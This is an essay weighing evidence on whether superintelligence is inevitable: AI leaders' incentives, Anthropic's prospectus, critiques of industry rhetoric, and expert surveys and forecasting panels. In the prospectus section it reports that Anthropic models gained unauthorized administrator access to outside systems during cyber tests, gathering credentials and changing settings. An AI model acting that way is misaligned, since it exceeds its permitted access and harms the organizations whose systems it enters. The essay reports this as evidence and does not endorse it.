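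AI companies are in a similar position. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of the filing it needed to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later it published its post on AI systems that might soon build their own successors. Fortune (2026) noted the timing and put the company's value at almost $1 trillion. Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement partly as a danger and called for an industry-wide pause, but an investor could also read the post as a forecast of extraordinary growth.

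Recruitment and regulation give leaders further reasons to sound confident. Researchers choosing between job offers will want to do the most important work, and a company that says it is close to AGI is claiming to offer it. Legislators who believe that AGI is near, and that only a few companies understand it, are likely to let those companies help write the rules.

A company selling shares wants investors to expect powerful AI soon, but not to expect lawsuits, a ban or human extinction. So we should discount a leader's enthusiasm more than their warnings, unless the warnings also advertise how powerful the product is.

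### What leaders know that outsiders don't

The best reason to take AI leaders' forecasts seriously is that their companies see results before anyone else does. The companies use unreleased models and can measure how much those models speed up their own research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds of more than 60 percent that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Unlike an outside economist, Clark could see how much of that work Claude was already doing.

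This advantage shrinks quickly as the forecast gets longer. Seeing next spring's model today helps leaders predict what AI will do next spring, but helps much less with predictions about 2040. It also gives them no special insight into whether Congress or the Chinese government will restrict AI, which is half of the question of inevitability. In the earlier formula, inside knowledge helps leaders estimate f (success if work goes on) but hardly helps them estimate e (whether it goes on).

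Companies also choose which internal measurements to publish, so a laboratory with one impressive result and three disappointing ones could release only the first. Publishing some data is still better than asking for trust, because other people can then argue about what it means. Anthropic's June post, as AfroTech quotes it, used "previously unreported data from within Anthropic", and people have already argued about what the company's figures for lines of code mean.

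### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs the speaker nothing to make, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that would cost much more for someone who didn't hold the belief it signals. If a roofer says a roof will last twenty years, that is cheap talk, but an offer to replace it free if it leaks in that time is a costly signal, because such offers would ruin a roofer who did bad work.

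By this standard, the companies' spending looks like very strong evidence that they sincerely believe AI is more than a fad. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic has committed $750 billion to computing, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. The company warns that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at that rate.

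But the spending does not show that anyone believes in superintelligence. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in that quarter. At that pace, which is unlikely to last, the company would take in more than $750 billion within two years, and even much slower growth could justify the contracts. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance of signing them if its leaders expect AI to disappoint, 50 percent if they expect it to be very profitable but never superintelligent, and 60 percent if they expect superintelligence. These numbers are made up, but with any reasonable numbers, the contracts are strong evidence that leaders don't expect AI to disappoint and almost no evidence of whether they expect superintelligence or only large profits.

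A leader can also bet on superintelligence without thinking it likely. If success would be worth $20 trillion, a 5 percent chance of it is worth $1 trillion, more than the whole $750 billion. If the bet failed, others would bear most of the loss. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls this "heads-we-win, tails-you-lose", since private firms and their investors keep the gains if the breakthroughs come.

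A company's plans for the money are better evidence of what its leaders expect than the amount is. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders really expect AI to take over AI research, though a company could automate its research without ever reaching superintelligence.

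Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, and left the industry over the risk from AI, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quotes Coxon's charge that the leading laboratories are "gambling with our lives". Coxon had inside knowledge and gave up a career, so his sincerity is hard to doubt. His resignation is evidence that he thinks AI is becoming dangerously powerful, but not that he thinks nobody can stop it, since a public warning would then have had less point.

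In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic also refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business for some of its principles. It has little bearing on when superintelligence will arrive, because a person could object to AI surveillance while expecting no further AI progress.

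### Speeches and the prospectus

Leaders can say nearly anything on a podcast, but under American law investors can sue over a false statement or an important omission in a prospectus. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, so we can compare what its leaders say on stage with what the company says under legal liability.

Anthropic warns in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which has merged with Musk's AI company. But the length of Anthropic's section probably reflects legal caution more than fear of AI, since leaving out a risk exposes a company to liability and including an unlikely one does it almost no harm. Quantinuum,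 a quantum computing company that nobody expects to endanger humanity, has 50,400 words of risk factors by Mills' count, compared with about 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta.

The filing's tone is also milder than that of Anthropic's leaders. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The matching passage in the filing gives no timeframe and covers only what autonomous systems "could" do. Mills thinks no company in modern history has gone to such existential extremes in a prospectus, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". Both are right, because Mills is comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz is comparing it with Anthropic's other statements.

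We can't tell from the filing alone whether the speeches exaggerate the risks or the filing understates them. A prospectus exists to protect investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about risks to the public, and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

The filing is most useful for the facts it reports. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic also told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Both disclosures deserve much more trust than an executive's predicted date for AGI, because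 the break-ins are bad for sales and a false claim about the research could bring a lawsuit.

### Barkett's comparison of two essays

Even a sincere leader can make an outcome seem more certain than the evidence allows. Barkett looks for this in Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times longer. The study uses critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that asks how a text's wording and omissions support someone's authority. Barkett read each essay on its own and then looked for what they shared, reasoning that features common to two rivals with such different styles probably reflect the position they occupy. The study finds four shared moves:

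- **Self-exemption.** The author rejects the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei says he dislikes the way AI leaders talk like prophets of salvation, then predicts a doubled human lifespan and cures for most cancers.
- **Teleological naturalization.** The author presents AGI as the next step in history, not as the result of choices. Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age".
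- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The author admits a risk and immediately absorbs it into an optimistic story. Altman raises the loss of jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The author describes a future that only companies like his can deliver, without mentioning revenue or competitors. "We" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

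The moves are easy to recognize once Barkett has pointed them out, but the evidence that Altman and Amodei both treat AGI as inevitable is uneven. It is fairly good for Altman, though he writes that the path is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold their will. For Amodei, Barkett relies on a passage that says "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", but that passage is about whether humanity is heading toward democracy and the rule of law, not whether anyone will build AGI.

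Barkett also examines only two essays and has no comparison group. Essays by climate campaigners or biotechnology founders might contain the same four moves, which would then be typical of optimistic manifestos in general. Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity, and that the study has no evidence about whether the essays persuaded readers.

### Does a motive make a forecast wrong?

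O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, goes further than Barkett. His December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema* describes talk of superintelligence as "politics masked as predictions". He argues that company leaders make themselves indispensable by warning of a catastrophe that only they can prevent, and that this draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. When they say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He also points out that for more than half a century people have kept predicting human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is soon enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to be held to account.

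O'Sullivan's criticism has force against bare predictions but very little against published results. A motive for making a claim does not make the claim false, so if Amodei publishes measurements and an argument, the way to answer him is to find a mistake in them. But when he asks us to take his word for something we can't check, his motives matter a great deal, because his word is then the evidence.

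Later events have also weakened some of his points. He wrote that AI companies had yet to show consistent paths to supporting themselves, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. And not every forecast gets pushed to a later date, since Legg has kept his at 2028.

Karpf (2026) makes a more careful criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepting that Amodei believes what he says but arguing that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also says that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI down would all benefit Anthropic. Altman and Musk, who run Anthropic's rivals, responded favorably to those proposals, which counts slightly against this view, though a whole industry may prefer to write its own rules. Delaying the share sale is also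 a weak test of sincerity, because someone who was terrified of AI, and sure that less careful companies would carry on regardless, might still want the money.

These objections don't undermine Karpf's main point, which is that it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation even when its leaders mean well. He also says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find profitable. A person could accept all of Amodei's forecasts about AI's capabilities and still agree with Karpf about who should make the rules.

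### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Forecasts about AI can affect how AI develops. Barkett draws on the sociology of expectations, a field that studies how promises about a technology attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make those promises more likely to come true. In O'Sullivan's account, investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies where the future seems to be happening, and governments delay regulation for fear of holding back their own firms. Other approaches to AI then lose money and people, which increases the favored approach's lead.

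In the formula, investors and researchers raise f and hesitant governments raise e. But expectations can raise f only as far as the technology allows. European princes paid alchemists for centuries without getting any gold. If today's methods can't lead to superintelligence, high expectations will lead to more spending on computers and greater disappointment, perhaps followed by a collapse in funding like those AI research suffered in the 1970s and late 1980s.

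There is no such limit on e, because whether governments restrain AI depends entirely on what people do. Fisher and Severini's point therefore applies in full, and a widespread belief that nobody can stop AGI helps to make itself true. But a forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. A prediction that superintelligence is coming soon and may kill everyone is an excellent reason to try to stop it, and Amodei's own forecasts led him to argue for slowing down.

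An experiment could show which effect is stronger. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either an article calling superintelligence inevitable or the same article with the outcome described as a choice, then ask them whether they support strict limits on AI. The experiment should test the claim that superintelligence is coming soon separately from the claim that nobody can stop it, because the first may well increase support for limits while the second reduces it.

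Anthropic's position reflects the second belief. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will voluntarily give outside evaluators access, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

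## Surveys of AI researchers

Most AI researchers don't run companies, and they gain much less from being believed than the people who do. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their pooled answer was an even chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every job, and their pooled answer was an even chance by 2116. Neither date supports the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, and the 69-year gap between them is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

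### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. They wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and got 2,778 responses (15 percent). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid giving people with strong views about AI's dangers a special reason to accept or refuse.

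For each milestone, respondents gave three years, each paired with a probability, such as 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

The average forecast can differ from what a typical researcher believes. If one person gives high-level machine intelligence a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2047 and another gives it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, though neither gives it even odds. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting curves to individual answers and averaging them both require judgment calls.

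The HLMI question went to 1,714 people. Their pooled forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

A separate group of 774, chosen at random from the same respondents, answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

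The forecast puts full automation 69 years after HLMI, which makes very little sense. A job is a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every job. Full automation should become possible by the time HLMI arrives, or shortly afterwards. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions, and the gap must come from the questions. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it wasn't a chance result.

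Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two differences that might matter. Before people gave a date for all jobs, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. That exercise probably brings hard cases to mind. (The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, which looks odd now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.)

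The other difference is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The full-automation forecast gives 10 percent for 2037 and 50 percent for 2116, so suppose it implies about 20 percent for 2047. For disruption alone to lower the HLMI forecast for that year from 50 percent to 20, respondents would have to see at least a 60 percent chance of a disaster that severely disrupts science by then, and few people are that pessimistic.

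An essay on the forum LessWrong, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, considers several other explanations and finds none completely satisfactory. It also notes that most people who report on these surveys mention only the HLMI date. Pooling the two questions gives a single date, 2073, but doesn't show which of the two contradictory answers was mistaken.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. Everyone asked about HLMI saw the same definition, but half were given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away.

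Researchers' pooled forecasts were 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 years for full automation. Such a large gap between two slightly different wordings of the question suggests that the researchers did not know how long it would take. Their answers support a much vaguer forecast. On both questions, the group gave at least a 10 percent chance that machines would overtake human workers by 2037, and at least a 50 percent chance that this would not happen before 2047.

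### The assumption of undisrupted science

The instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" matters even more for the question of inevitability, because it makes the HLMI forecast an estimate of f in the earlier formula, the chance of success if work goes on. The forecast does not estimate e, the chance that work does go on. A researcher who expected governments to ban advanced AI in 2030 could still have answered 2040, because the definition also included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption.

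The survey's forecast of about a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 assumes that nobody interferes with its development, so the overall chance is at most about 50 percent, and lower if there is any serious chance of restraint. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, so its chance by that date must be lower still. The survey therefore does not support the claim that superintelligence is unavoidable.

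Grace and colleagues asked 675 researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress, so there was no consensus for or against a slowdown.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs, including funding, researchers' effort and the fall in the cost of computing. Respondents thought all of these had contributed substantially, and the falling cost of computing most of all. If they are right, governments that cut off money or chips would slow AI down considerably, so f is well above h (the chance of success despite interference). But the evidence is weak, because so many people answered zero or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues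 suspected some had misunderstood the question.

### From human level to superintelligence

Surveys have covered superintelligence itself much less. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the best-known attempt, a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 of attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI society, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied.

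Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI was easier to meet than the one AI Impacts uses, because a machine qualified if it could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and to estimate how likely it was that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10 percent within two years of HLMI and 75 percent within thirty.

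The 75 percent figure depends heavily on who was surveyed. The median was 90 percent among people who had attended the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Among the most-cited technical researchers it was 50 percent, so the median respondent in that group saw even odds that the step from human level to far beyond it would take more than thirty years or never happen.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 282 people answered a similar question. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of HLMI, and a 60 percent chance within thirty. The thirty-year figure was 50 percent in 2016. But the question counted "vastly cheaper" as a way of being vastly better, so machines that only matched human ability would qualify if they were cheap enough. The respondents' median estimate for superintelligence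 in Bostrom's sense would therefore probably be lower.

We can roughly combine these answers. If HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, and superintelligence then has a 60 percent chance of following within thirty years, the chance of superintelligence by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. It should be somewhat higher, because HLMI might arrive after 2047 and superintelligence might follow quickly. The estimate mixes an average with a median, so it is only a rough guide, but it is far from certainty even for a date fifty years off and with no restraint.

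Researchers were also divided on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts asked them about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of 299 respondents, 29 percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. They answered before AI was doing a substantial share of AI research, and some might well answer differently today.

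### How the dates have moved

| Survey | Who answered | Even chance of human-level machines by | Even chance of automating all jobs by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 2040 | No question |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 2061 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors at two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | 2047 | 2116 |
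| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 people at a summit | No question | 2033 (over 90 percent of jobs) |

Opinion was once far more skeptical. Müller and Bostrom recovered the results of a vote at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 percent said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than fifty years. In Müller and Bostrom's own 2012–13 survey, only 4 percent of respondents said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 percent. The survey asked about a less demanding milestone, but the difference is still large.

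The HLMI date hardly moved for several years after 2016. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives 2060 as the median in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, though Zhang's team reworded many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier.

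Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks moved much less between those two surveys. AI Impacts asked again about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, and the forecasts moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven moved later. This makes it less clear that researchers had simply learned something from ChatGPT, which appeared between the surveys. Near-term forecasts may have little room to move, or ChatGPT may have changed researchers' mood about the distant future more than their view of what AI could do next. The new venues don't explain the jump, since people who had published at the two original conferences gave nearly the same answers as everyone else.

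The surveys count against O'Sullivan's complaint that human-level AI is always a couple of decades away. The date by which researchers gave HLMI an even chance was 45 years off in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, whereas it would have stayed 45 years off if it had kept receding.

All of these answers are at least three years old. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in 2025 that the group had run another in 2024, with results "coming soon".

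### Safety leaders and the AAAI panel

The shortest forecast in the table comes from a February 2026 survey of attendees at a summit on existential risk, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The organizers asked them when the chance of AGI would reach 50 percent. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median was 2033. About 22 percent gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030, and 73 percent did so by 2035.

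The organizers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. This leaves out the last tenth of jobs, which may be what pushes the full-automation date into the next century. The safety leaders had also seen two more years of rapid progress than the people who answered in 2023. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definition and the later date, and how much from who was surveyed.

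The choice of whom to ask surely affects the forecasts. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career guarding against it, so safety leaders are as self-selected as the heads of AI companies. Their agreement on short timelines is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, even though the two groups disagree about much else.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, seems to show more skepticism about AGI. AAAI (2025) published it with a long report on the future of the field. The 475 respondents were mostly academics, and about a fifth were students. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76 percent thought scaling up large language models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The actual question covered current AI approaches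 in general.

The 76 percent may not be a share of all 475 respondents, since they could choose which topics to answer. Only 36 percent of them answered the questions for another chapter of the same report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The headline's "dead end" also goes too far. A researcher can think that current methods won't be enough and still expect somebody to find better ones within ten years. The question gave no date, so the answers don't contradict the HLMI forecast. They are a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to speak for the field and says that reaching AGI only requires buying more computers.

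### Who answers and who refuses

People who find the subject silly may not answer surveys about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI for decades, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom checked for this bias by pressing 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. Their answers gave no sign that skeptics had stayed away, but three are too few to rule it out.

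AI Impacts was much more thorough. Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and highly cited researchers were also less likely to take part. People in Asia were somewhat underrepresented. Respondents who had taken their first degree there expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others, so correcting for the underrepresentation would make the pooled date slightly earlier.

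Such checks can't show whether respondents differ in their opinions from non-respondents of the same age, country and employer. With a response rate of 15 percent, such a difference could matter a lot. If respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 50 percent by 2047, and the people who ignored the email would have given it 30 percent, the true average for the field would be 33 percent. A larger sample doesn't help if the same kinds of people keep ignoring the email. There is no evidence of a difference that large, and Grace's survey had a higher response rate than most. Another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, had a rate of 4 percent.

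Grace and colleagues offer reassurance that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey: only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. But this also means that more than nine-tenths of these experts had not studied the question closely.

### Does building AI help to forecast it?

AI researchers know which methods work and which problems have resisted years of effort. This knowledge is useful, but it doesn't necessarily make them good at predicting dates, and studies in other fields have found that subject experts often forecast poorly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that AI experts, like company leaders, have no track record on AGI itself. Grace herself thought in 2018 that experts' guesses about timing were only weak evidence (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*).

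Researchers also disagree far too much for most of them to be right. When Adamczewski's reanalysis combined the questions about tasks and jobs, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for full automation by 2048. Averaging many guesses can still work well if their errors cancel out, but it fails if something biases them all in the same direction. The 69-year gap shows that the wording of a question can create such a bias.

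Experts' forecasts for the near future have sometimes been much too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on its LEAP panel expected the best AI systems to score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33 percent on one quarter's problems.

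Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 AI progress about as well as people who expected it later. Accuracy over that one year therefore doesn't show which group's dates for HLMI are more likely to be right.

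## Forecasting panels, tournaments and markets

Most surveys of AI researchers collect quick answers from people who haven't studied AI timelines. Forecasting panels try to do better by recruiting people with a record of accurate predictions, wording questions precisely and paying for accuracy. Forecasts from the most careful panel on AI imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, which is far from inevitable. But the panel's members have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so the true chance is probably higher.

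### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who qualified by their measured forecasting accuracy rather than their knowledge of AI. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2 percent of entrants in a world politics forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency.

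Members answer five or six questions about once a month. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. The institute also gives prizes for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. One well-known example, the Brier score, penalizes a forecast by (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 100 percent to sound decisive would raise the expected penalty to 0.30.

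Nobody can use this method in 2026 to reward a correct forecast about 2050. The institute plans to ask about both the near and the distant future, then see whether the people who do well on short-term questions agree about the long run.

Like other surveys, LEAP may attract participants who differ from the people it invites. Only about 7 percent of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's recruitment lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14 percent of those invited but 28 percent of respondents. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of those invited but 8 percent of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, their main results hardly changed.

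### A 40 percent chance by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave of questions, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

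The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that they will agree by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 percent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The results are rough because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' overall chances. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 30, 80 and 90 percent, and the chance of it coming by 2050, if it does come before 2100, at 90, 50 and 20 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But their overall chances are 27, 40 and 18 percent,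 with a median of 27 percent.

As the institute describes it, the LEAP question does not include the AI Impacts question's assumption that science will continue undisturbed. A panelist who expected a ban or a major war should therefore have given a lower number. This makes the 40 percent an estimate of P, the overall chance in the earlier formula, not f.

The panel's 40 percent estimate is also about AGI, and about whether experts will agree that a system qualifies. A system could outperform nine-tenths of lawyers, accountants and biologists without greatly exceeding the best of them, so the panel's chance of superintelligence by 2050 should be lower than 40 percent. This isn't a strict upper limit, because a secret or very expensive superintelligence would not meet the definition of AGI.

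In another Wave 8 question, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. A superintelligence in wide use would surely belong at level 10, so these figures give some idea of how likely each group thought one was by 2040. Both groups rated AI's importance higher than they had nine months earlier, and superforecasters' answers moved about twice as far as experts'.

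### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first wave described scenarios of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance of the slow one. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was.

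Those are different quantities. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may think the candidate's chance of winning is 90 percent. After the blogger titotal also raised this point, the institute corrected the report in December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 80 percent in Wave 8 doesn't have this problem because the institute asked for the chance that a majority would agree.

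The essay's other complaint was that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panelists had no option in which AI stagnates, which might have pushed their answers toward faster progress. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened.

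Events have supported the institute on software, since Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was already well over eight hours by spring 2026. But even a realistic scenario can influence the answers of people who read it. The essay cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. Few questions are that sensitive to wording, but the result is a good reason not to take the difference between 40 and 50 percent very seriously.

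### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran an earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. For four months, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The tournament ended on October 31, a month before ChatGPT was released. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports their forecasts of when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030, 21 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. Experts gave it 3, 46 and 85 percent for the same years.

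The tournament's participants disagreed more about AI than about anything else. Their answers also changed with the definition. In a follow-up survey, the institute described AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or a comparably profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13 percent chance of happening by 2070.

In 2025 the institute checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent.

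In Wave 8 of LEAP, superforecasters' answers implied about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2047, roughly twice what superforecasters in the tournament had given for 2050. The questions and the people differed, but much of the increase probably reflects a real change in superforecasters' views.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Anyone can post forecasts on the website Metaculus, which combines them into a single estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* counts nearly 2,000 responses to the site's main question about AGI. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033.

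Metaculus defines each milestone by a list of tests. A weakly general system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well at a language puzzle and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A general system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

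| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 21 percent by 2050, 75 percent by 2100 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 46 percent by 2050, 85 percent by 2100 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | One system passes four tests | Expected in July 2033 |
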